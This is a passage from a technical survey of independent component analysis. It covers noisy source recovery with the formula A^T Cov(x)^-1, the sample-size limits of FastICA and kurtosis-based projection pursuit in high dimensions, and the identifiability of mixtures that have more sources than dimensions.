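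Voss and colleagues point out that the formula needs only $\operatorname{Cov}(x)$, which the data give directly, and the directions of the columns of $A$. The column lengths don't matter because changing them only rescales the estimated sources. We can therefore find the best linear estimate without deciding how much of the Gaussian part belongs to the source and how much is noise, but we can't tell how accurate that estimate is. For example, if a single measurement is the sum of a coin flip and a Gaussian of equal variance, the best linear estimate is the measurement itself. This estimate is perfect if the Gaussian belongs to the source, but half its variance is noise if the Gaussian does not.

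FastICA does well because it approximates this formula, although it wasn't designed to. After whitening, $\operatorname{Cov}(x)$ is the identity matrix, so the best recovery matrix is the transpose of the whitened mixing matrix. FastICA and JADE estimate the whitened mixing matrix as a rotation, whose inverse is its transpose. Inverting their estimate therefore gives an approximation to the best recovery matrix, unlike inverting the true $A$.

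The difference can be calculated exactly for the example with columns at 60 degrees and noise of variance 1. The table gives angles in whitened coordinates for two sources of equal kurtosis, assuming unlimited data.

| Method | Angle from the best direction | Source variance divided by interference plus noise |
|---|---|---|
| Exact inverse of $A$ | 16.6° | 0.750 |
| Symmetric FastICA | 8.3° | 0.841 |
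| One-unit FastICA with cubic $g$ | 1.7° | 0.874 |
| $A^{\top}\operatorname{Cov}(x)^{-1}$ | 0° | 0.875 |

Koldovský and Tichavský's 2007 analysis explains this order for weak noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. The deviation from the best solution is proportional to $\sigma^2$ for the exact inverse and for every method that forces its outputs to be uncorrelated. For one-unit FastICA it is of order $\sigma^3$ or smaller. The best estimates of two sources are generally correlated because both contain some of the same noise, so a method with uncorrelated outputs cannot produce them. When the two sources are equally non-Gaussian, the symmetric FastICA solution is halfway between the best solution and the exact inverse. The paper's simulations, with 100,000 samples per run, matched these formulas. *On the Relation Between ICA and MMSE Based Source Separation* (Loesch and Yang, 2011) gives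 a similar small-noise analysis for ICA based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

This reverses the ranking that held for near-Gaussian sources without noise. The symmetric version is still the better choice when sampling error dominates, but its constraint becomes the larger problem with plenty of data and substantial noise. EFICA is more accurate than symmetric FastICA without noise, but it also has an error proportional to $\sigma^2$ and can lose its advantage.

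Estimating $A$ first is still reasonable, but inverting it is a mistake. Inserting an accurate estimate of the column directions, from PEGI or quasi-whitening, into $A^{\top}\operatorname{Cov}(x)^{-1}$ gives the result in the last row of the table, which no other linear method can beat.

A nonlinear estimate can sometimes do better. If a source takes only the values −1 and 1 and its estimate contains Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.5, taking the sign of the estimate gives the correct value 97.7% of the time. But this requires knowing the source's distribution, and for most sources much of the noise cannot be removed.

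### Noise that is not Gaussian

Methods based on cumulants depend on the noise being Gaussian, because non-Gaussian noise adds its own fourth cumulant to $\kappa_4(u^{\top}x)$. More data does not reduce this error. Its size depends on the squared variance of the noise multiplied by its excess kurtosis, so weak noise can matter if it is spiky. If the noise from a faulty sensor has a variance of 0.1 and an excess kurtosis of 100, its fourth cumulant is 1, the same as that of a source with a variance of 1 and an excess kurtosis of 1. An ICA algorithm may well return this noise as a source.

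Noise that is Gaussian at every moment can also violate the assumption if its strength varies. When the standard deviation is 0.5 half the time and 1.5 the other half, the noise as a whole has an excess kurtosis of 1.9. If the strength rises and falls in all sensors together, the noise in different sensors is dependent even when it is uncorrelated. Checking the noise only within short stretches of data would miss this, so the analyst should compare its variance across stretches.

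When each sensor has independent non-Gaussian noise, the noise in each sensor can be treated as an extra source whose column in the mixing matrix has a single non-zero entry. Forré's theorem still guarantees the columns' directions as long as no two columns are proportional, but there are now more sources than measurements, and quasi-whitening and PEGI do not apply. If the non-Gaussian noise is dependent across sensors, the theorem gives no guarantee because the model does not distinguish such noise from the sources.

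The recovery formula works with more kinds of noise than the methods for finding $A$. Voss and colleagues prove that $A^{\top}\operatorname{Cov}(x)^{-1}$ remains the best linear choice for noise of any distribution, as long as the noise is independent of the sources. If the noise is not Gaussian, the analyst needs to find the column directions another way, such as from a calibration recording in which one source is active at a time. *Nonparametric Evaluation of Noisy ICA Solutions* (2024) offers a score for choosing between fitted solutions under Gaussian noise. The score is based on characteristic functions and needs no estimate of $\Sigma$.

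## How many samples high-dimensional data need

With hundreds of dimensions, it is hard even to get close enough to the right solution for the Cramér–Rao bound to apply. An ICA algorithm searches over every direction, and the more dimensions there are, the more non-Gaussian some directions look by chance.

### Directions that follow a single data point

In whitened data, the squared length of a data point is $d$ on average, because each of its $d$ coordinates has variance 1. If we project all $n$ points onto the direction of one of them, that point has a projection of about $\sqrt d$, while the others mostly fall between −3 and 3. The one large value adds about $(\sqrt d)^4/n = d^2/n$ to the sample fourth moment, and therefore to the sample excess kurtosis in that direction, even if the data are purely Gaussian.

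| Samples $n$ | Dimensions $d$ | Projection of the point itself | $d^2/n$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 768 | 28 | 590 |
| 1,000,000 | 768 | 28 | 0.59 |
| 1,000,000 | 2,304 | 48 | 5.3 |

For a direction fixed in advance, the standard error of the kurtosis at a million samples is 0.005. The false direction's kurtosis of 0.59 is 120 standard errors from zero, so an ordinary normality test would reject overwhelmingly. The direction through the longest of a million Gaussian points gives an even higher kurtosis, about 0.9, and the maximum over all directions is at least that high.

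In the earlier example of 768 sources with an excess kurtosis of 0.1 each, the Cramér–Rao bound on the angular error was about 26 degrees at a million samples. But the sample excess kurtosis along the direction of each data point is about six times that of a true source. A method that maximised sample kurtosis perfectly would therefore return the directions of data points instead of the sources.

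The ratio $d^2/n$ is thus a baseline that an analyst can compute before running ICA. In real data, some points are much longer than average, so a safer baseline is the fourth power of the longest whitened point's length, divided by $n$. A component whose kurtosis is not well above this baseline may reflect a single sample. Contrast functions that grow more slowly avoid this problem. For example, if the contrast function's derivative is tanh, a projection of 28 adds only about 27 to a sum over a million samples.

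A search over enough dimensions can also produce negative excess kurtosis, which a single large value cannot. Grozavescu and Girolami (2026), in *Search Dimension in Unlabeled Projection Pursuit*, consider data with a large subspace of pure Gaussian noise. If the sample size $n$ is even and the subspace has at least $n-1$ dimensions, it contains a direction with a sample excess kurtosis of exactly −2, the lowest possible value. With that many free coefficients, one can solve linear equations for a direction that projects half the points to one value and half to another. The true excess kurtosis along that direction is zero.

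Two-dimensional plots are no more reliable. *Kurtosis-based projection pursuit for matrix-valued data* (2021) cites a result by Pires and Branco that, when $d \ge n-1$, some projection of the data onto a plane reproduces any chosen arrangement of $n$ points, such as one that spells a word, up to shifting, stretching and shearing.

### What pure noise can look like

Statisticians call the search for interesting low-dimensional views of data projection pursuit, and ICA by maximising non-Gaussianity is a case of it. Bickel, Kur and Nadler (2018), in *Projection pursuit in high dimensions*, asked which projections a cloud of purely Gaussian points can show as $n$ and $d$ both grow. They found three regimes:

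- If $d/n$ goes to infinity, some projection comes close to any distribution one cares to name.
- If $d/n$ approaches a positive constant, some distributions are out of reach, but various non-Gaussian ones are not.
- If $d/n$ goes to zero, every projection looks Gaussian.

In the middle regime, projections that use only a few of the $d$ variables still look Gaussian. Bickel and his co-authors list ICA among the methods these results limit.

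The kurtosis calculation gave a false value of 0.59 for a million samples in 768 dimensions, even though $d/n = 0.0008$ seems to put them in the safe third regime. The two results are consistent because Bickel and colleagues compare distribution functions. How far out a single point lies hardly affects a distribution function, as in Sokol and colleagues' theorem, but it does affect the fourth moment. The sample kurtosis is safe only when $n$ is much larger than $d^2$, while the distribution function needs $n$ to be much larger than $d$.

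Later work has tried to describe the middle regime exactly. *High-Dimensional Projection Pursuit* (Zhou and Montanari, 2022) gives outer bounds on the set of distributions that can appear. *Which exceptional low-dimensional projections of a Gaussian point cloud can be found* (Montanari and Zhou, 2024) describes a set of distributions that an efficient iterative algorithm can reach. The second result matters more for ICA, because a false direction does harm only if an algorithm finds it.

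Huang, Sellke and Sun (2026), in *Algorithmic threshold for high-dimensional projection pursuit I*, found the exact limit for a large class of algorithms. The class contains those whose output changes by at most a fixed multiple of any change in the data, which covers many gradient-based methods. If we ignore the sign of the projections, such algorithms can reach exactly the distributions of $|X|$ (and limits of these), where

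$$X = \int_0^1 \sigma_t\,dB_t,\qquad \mathbb{E}\big[(\sigma_t-1)^2\big]\le \frac dn \quad\text{at every time } t.$$

Here $B_t$ is Brownian motion, a continuous random walk whose position at time 1 is standard Gaussian. The non-negative step size $\sigma_t$ may depend on the walk so far. If $\sigma_t = 1$ throughout, $X$ is Gaussian. The ratio $d/n$ limits the total departure from $\sigma_t = 1$, so $X$ stays within a root mean square distance of $\sqrt{d/n}$ of a standard Gaussian.

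One way to use the budget is to take larger steps when the walk is far from zero and smaller steps when it is close, which makes the tails heavier. For small $d/n$ and a projection with variance 1, the largest excess kurtosis this can give is about $8.5\sqrt{d/n}$. The opposite choice of steps gives about $-8.5\sqrt{d/n}$. For a million samples in 768 dimensions, the magnitude is about 0.24.

This false kurtosis is smaller than the 0.59 from a single point, but harder to remove. It comes from slight shifts across the whole sample, so deleting extreme points does not help. A search with tanh can also exploit similar shifts. Huang and colleagues leave open which other projections exist but cannot be found by their class of algorithms.

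### The limit for any method

A sample-size limit can apply to every possible method, to every method that runs in a reasonable time, or to only one algorithm. Auddy and Yuan (2023) studied the first two kinds of limit in *Large Dimensional Independent Component Analysis*, for the full ICA model with $d$ sources, $d$ measurements and no noise. They assume that every source has bounded moments of order slightly above eight, and that all sources except possibly one have an absolute excess kurtosis between two positive constants. The remaining source may have zero excess kurtosis, because the directions of the other sources determine its direction.

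They measure error as the sine of the angle between an estimated direction and the true one, taking either the worst source or the root mean square over all sources. The minimax error is the error of the best method on the mixing matrix and sources that are hardest for it. Their first theorem shows that this error is at least a constant times the smaller of $\sqrt{d/n}$ and 1. An error of $\varepsilon$ therefore requires on the order of $d/\varepsilon^2$ samples. This rate agrees with the Cramér–Rao calculation, but the theorem does not require $d$ to be small relative to $n$.

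Maximising the sample kurtosis cannot reach this limit. Auddy and Yuan prove that if $n$ is below some constant times $d^2$, the sample kurtosis is very likely to be wrong by at least 4 in some direction. This is consistent with the single-point calculation, because at $n = d^2/4$ each data point already produces a false value of about 4. Auddy and Yuan also prove that the direction with the highest sample kurtosis becomes perpendicular to every true source direction as $d$ grows.

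A vector can be nearly perpendicular to every axis of a complete set. If a vector of length 1 spreads evenly over 768 axes, its coefficient on each is $1/\sqrt{768} = 0.036$, which is an angle of 88 degrees. A typical data point has a direction like this because every source contributes to it.

The proof's bound is weak at realistic dimensions, though. It limits the overlap with the nearest source to a constant times $\sqrt{d^{-1/4}\log d}$. Even if that constant is 1, the bound is 1.1 for $d = 768$, which rules nothing out because no overlap can exceed 1. The bound does not fall below one half until $d$ reaches about 20 million. At realistic dimensions, the single-point calculation is better evidence that kurtosis fails.

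Auddy and Yuan also construct an estimator that does reach the $\sqrt{d/n}$ rate with a number of samples proportional to $d$:

1. Choose up to $9^d$ directions that cover the whole sphere, so that every direction is close to one of them.
2. Estimate the fourth moment along each direction with a robust average, which limits the influence of any single large value.
3. Find the set of $d$ perpendicular directions and kurtosis values that best fits all these estimates together.

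Step 2 removes the false peaks at single data points. The method is useless in practice because 768 dimensions would require up to $10^{733}$ directions in step 1. Its existence shows only that the samples contain enough information.

A different measure of non-Gaussianity can also avoid the false peaks. In *Wasserstein Projection Pursuit of Non-Gaussian Signals*, Mukherjee, Mukherjee and Ghoshdastidar (2023) look for the projections farthest from Gaussian in the 2-Wasserstein distance. A single point at $\sqrt d$ adds only about $d/n$ to the square of this distance. They prove that when a few non-Gaussian directions are hidden among many nearly Gaussian ones, the maximum lies close to the true non-Gaussian subspace if $d/n$ is below a small enough constant and the tails are light. They give no efficient way to find that maximum.

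### The limit for efficient methods

For methods that run in a reasonable time, the best known requirement is of order $d^2$ samples. Auddy and Yuan support it with a low-degree argument, which considers only estimates that are polynomials in the data of degree up to a multiple of $\log d$. These are easier to analyse than efficient methods in general, and they include versions of many standard procedures, such as repeatedly multiplying a vector by a matrix of moments.

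The proof compares two mixing matrices whose directions differ by up to 45 degrees. Any good estimator would give a polynomial whose average under one matrix is large compared with its typical size under the other. When $n$ is below a constant times $d^2/(\log d)^{10}$, no low-degree polynomial has a ratio above 2, so no low-degree estimator is consistent at those sample sizes.

This is strong evidence that efficient methods need about $d^2$ samples, but not a proof, because an efficient algorithm need not be a low-degree polynomial. The logarithm also matters at realistic sizes. For $d = 768$, $(\log d)^{10}$ is about 170 million and $d^2$ is about 590,000, so with a constant of 1 the theorem would not rule out any sample size. The theorem establishes only how the requirement grows for very large $d$. *Feature learning from non-Gaussian inputs* (Ricci, Bardone and Goldt, 2025) cites a separate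 analysis, of algorithms that use the data only through averages, which also leads to $d^2$.

The other half of the argument is an efficient estimator that succeeds with a number of samples of order $d^2$. Auddy and Yuan keep the FastICA update with kurtosis but replace its random start:

1. Estimate the fourth cumulants from one half of the sample, arranged as a $d^2\times d^2$ matrix. Subtracting the sample mean of the products $x_ix_j$ first reduces the error from order $\sqrt{d^3/n}$ to $\sqrt{d^2/n}$.
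2. Without sampling error, this matrix has rank $d$. Use the other half of the sample to estimate the $d$ directions that matter, and discard the rest.
3. Combine the cumulants with a random $d\times d$ matrix $G$. This gives a $d\times d$ matrix whose eigenvectors are the source directions $a_k$, with eigenvalues $k_4(s_k)\,a_k^{\top}Ga_k$.
4. Repeat step 3 at least of order $d^2$ times, keep the result with the largest leading singular value, and start FastICA from the leading vector.
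5. After a number of updates proportional to $\log d$, remove the source found and look for the next.

Step 4 works because the largest of $d^2$ random values is likely to be clearly larger than the $d$ values it is compared with in a single draw. With enough samples, the sine of the angle between the starting vector and a true direction is then at most ¼. The final error is of order $\sqrt{d/n}$, the same as for the impractical method. The calculation is still demanding, because the matrix in step 1 has 350 billion entries for $d = 768$.

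Repeating FastICA from many random starts is not a substitute. With 768 perpendicular source directions, a random start's largest overlap with any of them is typically about 0.12. Taking the best of a million starts raises this only to about 0.23, and the number of starts needed to reach a fixed overlap grows exponentially with $d$.

### What the kurtosis assumption hides

The theorems assume the lowest excess kurtosis stays fixed as $d$ and $n$ grow, and include its effect in their constants. This is reasonable for Laplace or uniform sources, but for nearly Gaussian sources those constants can matter more than the powers of $d$.

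In the proofs, the starting vector is useful only if the error in the estimated cumulants is small compared with $k_4$. Since that error is of order $\sqrt{d^2/n}$, the method needs on the order of $d^2/k_4^2$ samples. The final error is of order $\sqrt{d/n}$ divided by $|k_4|$. Its square, $d/(n\,k_4^2)$, has the same form as the total interference in the Cramér–Rao bound for near-Gaussian sources. At $k_4 = 0.1$, getting a useful starting vector and reaching a given final error each take 100 times as many samples as at $k_4 = 1$. In 768 dimensions, the starting vector then needs 59 million samples times an unknown constant.

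False directions can reach a sample kurtosis of $d^2/n$ from single points and $8.5\sqrt{d/n}$ from slight shifts in the whole sample. A true source can have the highest sample kurtosis only if $k_4$ exceeds both values. The table gives the sample sizes these conditions require for 768 dimensions.

| Excess kurtosis of the sources | To exceed single points, $d^2/k_4$ | To exceed shifts in the whole sample, $72d/k_4^2$ |
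|---|---|---|
| 3 (Laplace) | 200,000 | 6,100 |
| 0.1 | 5.9 million | 5.5 million |
| 0.01 | 59 million | 550 million |

These figures are necessary even for a perfect kurtosis search, but a real algorithm may still miss the peaks. A contrast function that is less sensitive to outliers can relax the first condition but not the second. The first condition also does not apply to sources with negative excess kurtosis, since a single outlier only raises kurtosis. Grozavescu and Girolami accordingly prove that, up to logarithms and model-dependent factors, about $d/k_4^2$ samples are enough for the lowest point of a clipped version of the sample kurtosis to lie near the true direction. They assume light tails and a search that finds the lowest point.

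### An earlier bound that is nearly linear

Nine years before Auddy and Yuan's work, *Max vs Min* (Vempala and Xiao, 2014) presented a polynomial-time algorithm with a sample bound that grows almost linearly in $d$. This seems at first to contradict the $d^2$ limit for efficient methods.

Vempala and Xiao's method gives each sample $x$ the complex weight $e^{iu^{\top}x}$, where $u$ is a random vector, and computes a weighted covariance matrix. Its eigenvectors are the source directions, but an eigenvector is easy to estimate only if its eigenvalue is well separated from the others. Earlier methods needed every gap between neighbouring eigenvalues to be large enough, and the smallest gap among $d$ random values is only about $1/d^2$. Vempala and Xiao use only the largest gap, which shrinks far more slowly as $d$ grows. They split the space in two at that gap and repeat the process inside each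 part. The same idea applied to ordinary fourth cumulants still needs about $d^2$ samples, and the complex weights reduce the bound further.

In full, the bound is a constant times

$$d\cdot\frac{K^2M^4\log^7 d}{\Delta^6\varepsilon^2},\qquad\text{for}\quad \varepsilon < \frac{\Delta^3}{10^8M^2\log^3 d}.$$

Here $\Delta$ is the smallest absolute excess kurtosis, $M$ is at least the largest fifth absolute moment, the source vector has length at most $K\sqrt d$, and $\varepsilon$ is the permitted error. The condition on $\varepsilon$ makes the bound very large. For sources with two equally likely values, which have $\Delta = 2$ and $M = K = 1$, the permitted error in 768 dimensions must be below $3\times10^{-10}$. Even with a leading constant of 1, the bound is then about $10^{26}$ samples, compared with 590,000 for $d^2$, so the two results do not conflict.

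The two results conflict in principle once $d$ is large enough for a linear bound to fall below a quadratic one. Part of the explanation is that $e^{iu^{\top}x}$ is not a low-degree polynomial when $u^{\top}x$ is large, so the low-degree theorem does not cover the method. The proof of the linear bound also has a gap. The weighted covariance divides by the average of $e^{iu^{\top}x}$, which for whitened data has magnitude about $e^{-d\sigma^2/2}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the entries of $u$. Vempala and Xiao bound the error in estimating this average, but not how much dividing by such a small number magnifies errors.

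With the $\sigma$ that the theorem prescribes, the division is harmless for two-valued sources until $d$ reaches the billions. But the linear bound falls below $d^2$ only when $d$ exceeds about $10^{37}$, where the average is around $e^{-10^{26}}$, too small to estimate from any sample. The linear rate is therefore doubtful where it would contradict the $d^2$ limit, so an analyst has no reason to expect success with fewer samples.

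### The search phase of FastICA

The efficient estimator needs a special starting point, but most users run FastICA from a random one. Ricci and colleagues study how many samples FastICA needs from a random start in a simple case. Their data are Gaussian in every direction except one, called $v$, along which they add a random variable that equals 1 or −1 with equal probability. They then whiten the data so that $v$ can't be found from the covariance.

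A random start has an overlap of only about $1/\sqrt d$ with $v$. The algorithm spends its first steps trying to increase this overlap from almost nothing, which is called the search phase. For FastICA with kurtosis, a short calculation shows what makes it hard:

1. With exact expectations, the update returns $k_4\alpha^3v$, where $\alpha$ is the current overlap. At $\alpha = 1/\sqrt d$, this vector has length $|k_4|/d^{3/2}$.
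2. Averages over $n$ samples add a random error of about $\sqrt{6/n}$ in each of the $d$ coordinates, which gives an error vector of length $\sqrt{6d/n}$.
3. The useful part is longer than the error only if $n$ exceeds $6d^4/k_4^2$.
4. With fewer samples, the new overlap is about $|k_4|\sqrt{n/(6d^4)}$. This is an improvement on $1/\sqrt d$ only if $n$ exceeds $6d^3/k_4^2$.

Cubing speeds up FastICA near a solution but slows it down at the start, when the overlap is small and its cube is tiny. Ricci and colleagues prove the same thresholds for smooth contrast functions with bounded derivatives. With fewer than about $d^3$ samples, one step leaves the overlap at the level of a random guess. Between $d^3$ and $d^4$ samples, one step improves the overlap, but the new overlap still shrinks as $d$ grows. At $d^4$ samples, one step recovers $v$ almost perfectly.

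They conclude that FastICA needs at least about $d^4$ samples, but the theorem covers only the first step. If each step uses a fresh sample of size $d^{3.2}$, repeating the calculation without constants gives successive squared overlaps of about $d^{-1}$, $d^{-0.8}$ and $d^{-0.2}$, and the next step succeeds. In their simulations, FastICA recovered $v$ at that sample size, though slowly and with large fluctuations. It succeeded within a few steps at $d^4$ and never left the search phase at $d^2$. Reusing the same sample at every step gave similar results. So $d^4$ is better read as the sample size needed for quick and reliable recovery, while progress of any kind starts around $d^3$.

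Having more non-Gaussian sources also helps. If all $d$ sources have the same excess kurtosis, they all contribute to the first update, and their combined contribution exceeds the error once $n$ is above about $0.4\,d^3/k_4^2$. For 768 Laplace sources, that is 20 million samples. The Cramér–Rao bound allows one per cent total interference with only 51,000 samples, so the search can need far more samples than the final estimate here.

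### Stochastic gradient descent and smoothing

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) changes the direction slightly after every sample instead of averaging over the whole data set. Ricci and colleagues apply an existing result to show that, in the one-direction model, order $d^3\log^2d$ samples are enough for SGD but order $d^3$ are not. SGD needs fewer samples than one step of FastICA because it makes many small improvements.

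To get down to about $d^2$ samples, they smooth the loss, which is the average contrast that the algorithm optimises. The algorithm averages the contrast over many directions of the form $w+\lambda z$, rescaled to length 1, where $w$ is the current direction and $z$ is a random unit vector perpendicular to it. The loss is almost flat around a random start, but with $\lambda$ as large as $d^{1/4}$, the average includes directions far from $w$ and so contains information that the local slope lacks.

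Smoothing works only with a suitable contrast function. After whitening, the non-Gaussian direction first shows up in the fourth-order part of the loss. The usual FastICA contrasts also contain a second-order part, which responds to variance. Whitened data have the same variance in every direction, so this part adds only noise, and SGD with such a contrast still needs about $d^3$ samples after smoothing. Kurtosis has no second-order part, so SGD with it needs only about $d^2$ samples. In general, the user would have to match the contrast to the unknown source, which Ricci and colleagues say is not possible in practice. Their proof also requires the ratio of the data density to a Gaussian density to be bounded. This excludes heavy-tailed data, where kurtosis is least reliable.

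### Faster recovery on photographs

Ricci and colleagues also ran FastICA on small patches of photographs from the ImageNet collection. With $n = 2d$ patches, the loss on held-out patches stayed close to its starting value, as expected in the search phase. With $n = 2d^2$, FastICA found a non-Gaussian direction from the start, far sooner than expected from the one-direction model.

They tested some explanations. Skewness cannot be responsible, because the usual contrast functions are symmetric. When they built a source with skewness but no excess kurtosis, FastICA did not find it. Laplace sources in the artificial model followed the same thresholds as before, although with larger fluctuations in finite samples. The patches themselves were strongly non-Gaussian. The ratio of the fourth moment along a learned direction to that along a random one was greater than 2, the value a Laplace source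 would give.

The number of samples needed falls with the square of the kurtosis, which fits their explanation that strong non-Gaussianity compensates for FastICA's slow search. Photographs also have many non-Gaussian directions, whereas the model has one, and the count for $d$ sources was $d^3$ instead of $d^4$. The experiment did not separate these two effects, but it shows that thresholds from artificial data can be too pessimistic when the structure is strong. This finding is of little help for nearly Gaussian sources.

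### From powers of d to a sample size

The table compares the limits for sources with a fixed, clearly non-zero excess kurtosis. It omits logarithms and sets every unknown constant to 1.

| What the limit applies to | Samples | For $d = 768$ |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, with unlimited computing time | $d$ | 768 |
| Efficient methods, according to the low-degree argument | $d^2$ | 590,000 |
| Smoothed SGD with kurtosis, one non-Gaussian direction | $d^2$ | 590,000 |
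| Plain SGD, one non-Gaussian direction | $d^3$ | 450 million |
| FastICA in one step from a random start, one non-Gaussian direction | $d^4$ | 350 billion |

Only the first row is an impossibility result for every method. Failure with fewer than $d^4$ samples in the last row is a reason to change the starting point or the algorithm, since the data may contain ample information. The theorems do not give usable values for the constants. If an efficient method actually needed $10d^2$ samples, 768 dimensions would require 5.9 million, and a data set of one million would be too small even though it exceeds $d^2$.

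According to Auddy and Yuan, the number of samples efficient methods need is the larger of $d^2$ and $d/\varepsilon^2$, again up to logarithms and constants. The required accuracy $\varepsilon$ therefore affects this number only when it is below $1/\sqrt d$, which for 768 dimensions is an angle of about 2 degrees. At coarser accuracies, finding the directions takes more samples than refining them.

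Reducing the number of dimensions searched is therefore often the most effective remedy. Keeping 50 of 768 dimensions lowers $d^2$ from about 590,000 to 2,500. Grozavescu and Girolami tested this with an oracle, a search restricted to the subspace known to contain the signal. With 4,096 samples, the weakest signal it could recover had about the same strength on their scale when the data had 32 dimensions (0.91) as when it had 1,024 (0.92). But as the number of dimensions searched rose from 2 to 32, the strength of the weakest recoverable signal grew roughly as that number to the power 0.33, much faster than the power of 1/8 that their theory suggested.

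In practice, the analyst usually has to estimate the subspace, most often with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions of highest variance. In the same experiment, PCA could recover the subspace at a strength of 0.68 in 32 dimensions but needed 2.20 in 1,024 dimensions. Because PCA selects by variance alone, it can also keep a strong but irrelevant direction in place of a weak source, and ICA cannot recover a source whose direction PCA has dropped.

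## When there are more sources than dimensions

If $m$ exceeds $d$, the equation $x = As$ has more unknowns than equations, so the same measurement $x$ can come from many source vectors $s$. Wang and Seigal point out that although the data no longer determine the sources, they may still determine the mixing matrix.

When three sources are mixed into two dimensions and each is zero most of the time, a scatter plot of the data shows three lines through the origin, one along each column of $A$, so the directions are easy to read off. A point between the lines is ambiguous, because any two of the three sources could have produced it, and so could all three together.

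The best linear estimate of source $j$ recovers a share $a_j^{\top}(AA^{\top})^{-1}a_j$ of its variance. These shares add up to $d$ over all $m$ sources, so the average share is $d/m$. With ten times as many sources as dimensions, the best linear estimates recover on average only a tenth of a source's variance, even if $A$ is known exactly.

Nonlinear estimates can do much better if the sources have a special form. For example, the single measurement $x = s_1 + 2s_2$ determines both sources if each is either −1 or 1, because the four combinations give four different values. Sparsity also helps, because if every set of $d$ columns of $A$ is linearly independent, a noise-free measurement has at most one explanation with $d/2$ or fewer active sources.

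### Which directions the data determine

Eriksson and Koivunen proved in 2004 that if no source is Gaussian, $A$ is identifiable exactly when no two of its columns lie on the same line. This condition sets no upper limit on $m$, so $A$ can be identifiable even with a thousand sources in two dimensions.

Two Gaussian sources make $A$ unidentifiable, as in ordinary ICA. Wang and Seigal settle the remaining case of one Gaussian source. The columns of the non-Gaussian sources remain identifiable, but the Gaussian source's column may not be, because Gaussian variance can move between sources without changing the data.

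In one of their examples, the columns are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the third source is Gaussian with variance 2, and the second source contains an independent Gaussian part, also of variance 2. The data have the same distribution if the first source contains the Gaussian part instead, with variance 1, and the third source is a Gaussian of variance 1 with column (1, 2). In both versions, the Gaussian parts contribute variances of 2 and 4 to the two measurements and a covariance of 2.

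In general, the Gaussian column is identifiable when no linear combination of the matrices $a_ja_j^{\top}$ equals $bb^{\top}$ for a new direction $b$. Wang and Seigal prove that, for randomly chosen columns, this condition holds when $m \le d(d-1)/2$ and fails when $m > d(d-1)/2 + 1$. With 768 dimensions, the first bound is 294,528 sources.

They also prove that identifiable matrices can come arbitrarily close to an unidentifiable one. If we add a third measurement to the example and change the third column to $(1, 1, t)$, the matrix is invertible for every nonzero $t$, so Comon's theorem applies. But if the noise in the third measurement is much larger than $t$, that measurement adds almost no information, and the analyst is effectively left with the two-dimensional problem.

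### Squares of columns

Ordinary ICA relies on the columns of $A$ being linearly independent, which is impossible when $m > d$. Their squares, the $d \times d$ matrices $a_ja_j^{\top}$, can still be independent, because symmetric matrices of that size form a space of dimension $d(d+1)/2$. The fourth cumulants contain these squares. Arranged as a $d^2 \times d^2$ matrix, they equal

$$\sum_j k_4(s_j)\,b_jb_j^{\top} = B\,D\,B^{\top},$$

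where $b_j$ is $a_ja_j^{\top}$ written out as one long vector, $B$ has the $b_j$ as its columns, and $D$ is diagonal. This has the same form as the covariance in ordinary ICA, with squares in place of columns.

The squares of three directions in the plane, 60 degrees apart, are linearly independent, but those of four directions 45 degrees apart are not, because the first and third squares have the same sum as the second and fourth, the identity matrix. If the columns of four sources lie along these four directions and have equal length, and the sources have equal kurtosis, the fourth cumulant is the same in every direction of the plane, so no method based on fourth cumulants can find the columns, even though no two of them are close together. Higher powers of the columns can still be linearly independent, but using them requires higher cumulants, which are harder to estimate.

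*Fourier PCA and Robust Tensor Decomposition* turns this idea into an algorithm with a guarantee:

1. Pick two random points and estimate the fourth derivatives of the log characteristic function of $x$ at each. At zero these derivatives are the fourth cumulants. At another point they have the same structure with different weights.
2. Arrange the two sets of derivatives as matrices $BD_1B^{\top}$ and $BD_2B^{\top}$.
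3. Multiply the first by the inverse of the second, within the $m$-dimensional space that the squares span. The eigenvectors of the product are the columns of $B$, even though they are not perpendicular.
4. Convert each column of $B$ back into a $d \times d$ matrix and read off $a_j$.

Step 3 needs two matrices because many sets of vectors can produce the same matrix of the form $BDB^{\top}$. It also needs the ratio of a source's weight in $D_1$ to its weight in $D_2$ to differ from source to source.

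### How much error the method tolerates

With real data, both matrices contain sampling error. The paper proves that the recovered columns of $B$ are accurate to within $\epsilon$ if the error in each matrix is at most

$$\frac{\epsilon\,L^2\,\sigma_{\min}^3}{2^{11}\,c^3\,U\,m^2}\,\min(\Omega, 1).$$

Here $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest singular value of $B$, which is zero when the squares are linearly dependent, and $c$ is the ratio of the largest singular value to the smallest. The weights have absolute values between $L$ and $U$, and $\Omega$ is the smallest gap between their ratios.

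If $\sigma_{\min}$ halves while the largest singular value stays the same, $c$ doubles and the tolerated error falls by a factor of 64. Since sampling error shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$, the guarantee then requires 4,096 times as many samples. Two similar columns are enough to make $\sigma_{\min}$ small, because it is at most the sine of the angle between them, so at 5 degrees it is at most 0.09.

Random columns in high dimension are far from having this problem. For 7,680 random columns in 768 dimensions, random matrix theory gives $\sigma_{\min}$ of about 0.84 and $c$ of about 4. Even so, the bound is no use for choosing a sample size. With $L$, $U$ and $\Omega$ all set to 1, it allows an error of only about $10^{-13}\epsilon$, mostly because of the factors $m^2$ and $2^{11}$. The paper's full sample bound has an unspecified constant in an exponent, so it gives no number. These are sufficient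 conditions, and the algorithm may work with far less data.

Wang and Seigal used simulations to test a related method on mixtures that include a Gaussian source. The method decomposes the fourth cumulants to find the mixing-matrix columns of the non-Gaussian sources, then searches the covariance for the Gaussian source's column. In six dimensions, the error fell as the sample grew, both for exponential sources and for Student's t sources with 5 degrees of freedom. The Student's t sources are a hard test because their sample fourth cumulants have infinite variance.

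They also fitted 114 sources to 49-pixel image patches, separately on each half of a data set, with 400,000 patches per half. The two sets of columns looked alike, and the estimated Gaussian columns had a cosine similarity of 0.99. So a fit with more than twice as many sources as dimensions can be repeatable on real data, at least at this size.

### Different mixtures that look the same

In low dimension, the problem gets much harder when the columns are crowded together. Suppose ten sources in the plane have the same symmetric distribution, and their columns have equal length and are 18 degrees apart. Rotating all the columns by 9 degrees leaves every cumulant of the data below the twentieth unchanged. The twentieth varies with direction, but only by about one part in 92,000 either way, which is too little for any realistic sample to reveal.

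The limit in this example applies only to methods based on cumulants. If the ten sources were usually zero and there was no noise, their lines would be visible in a scatter plot.

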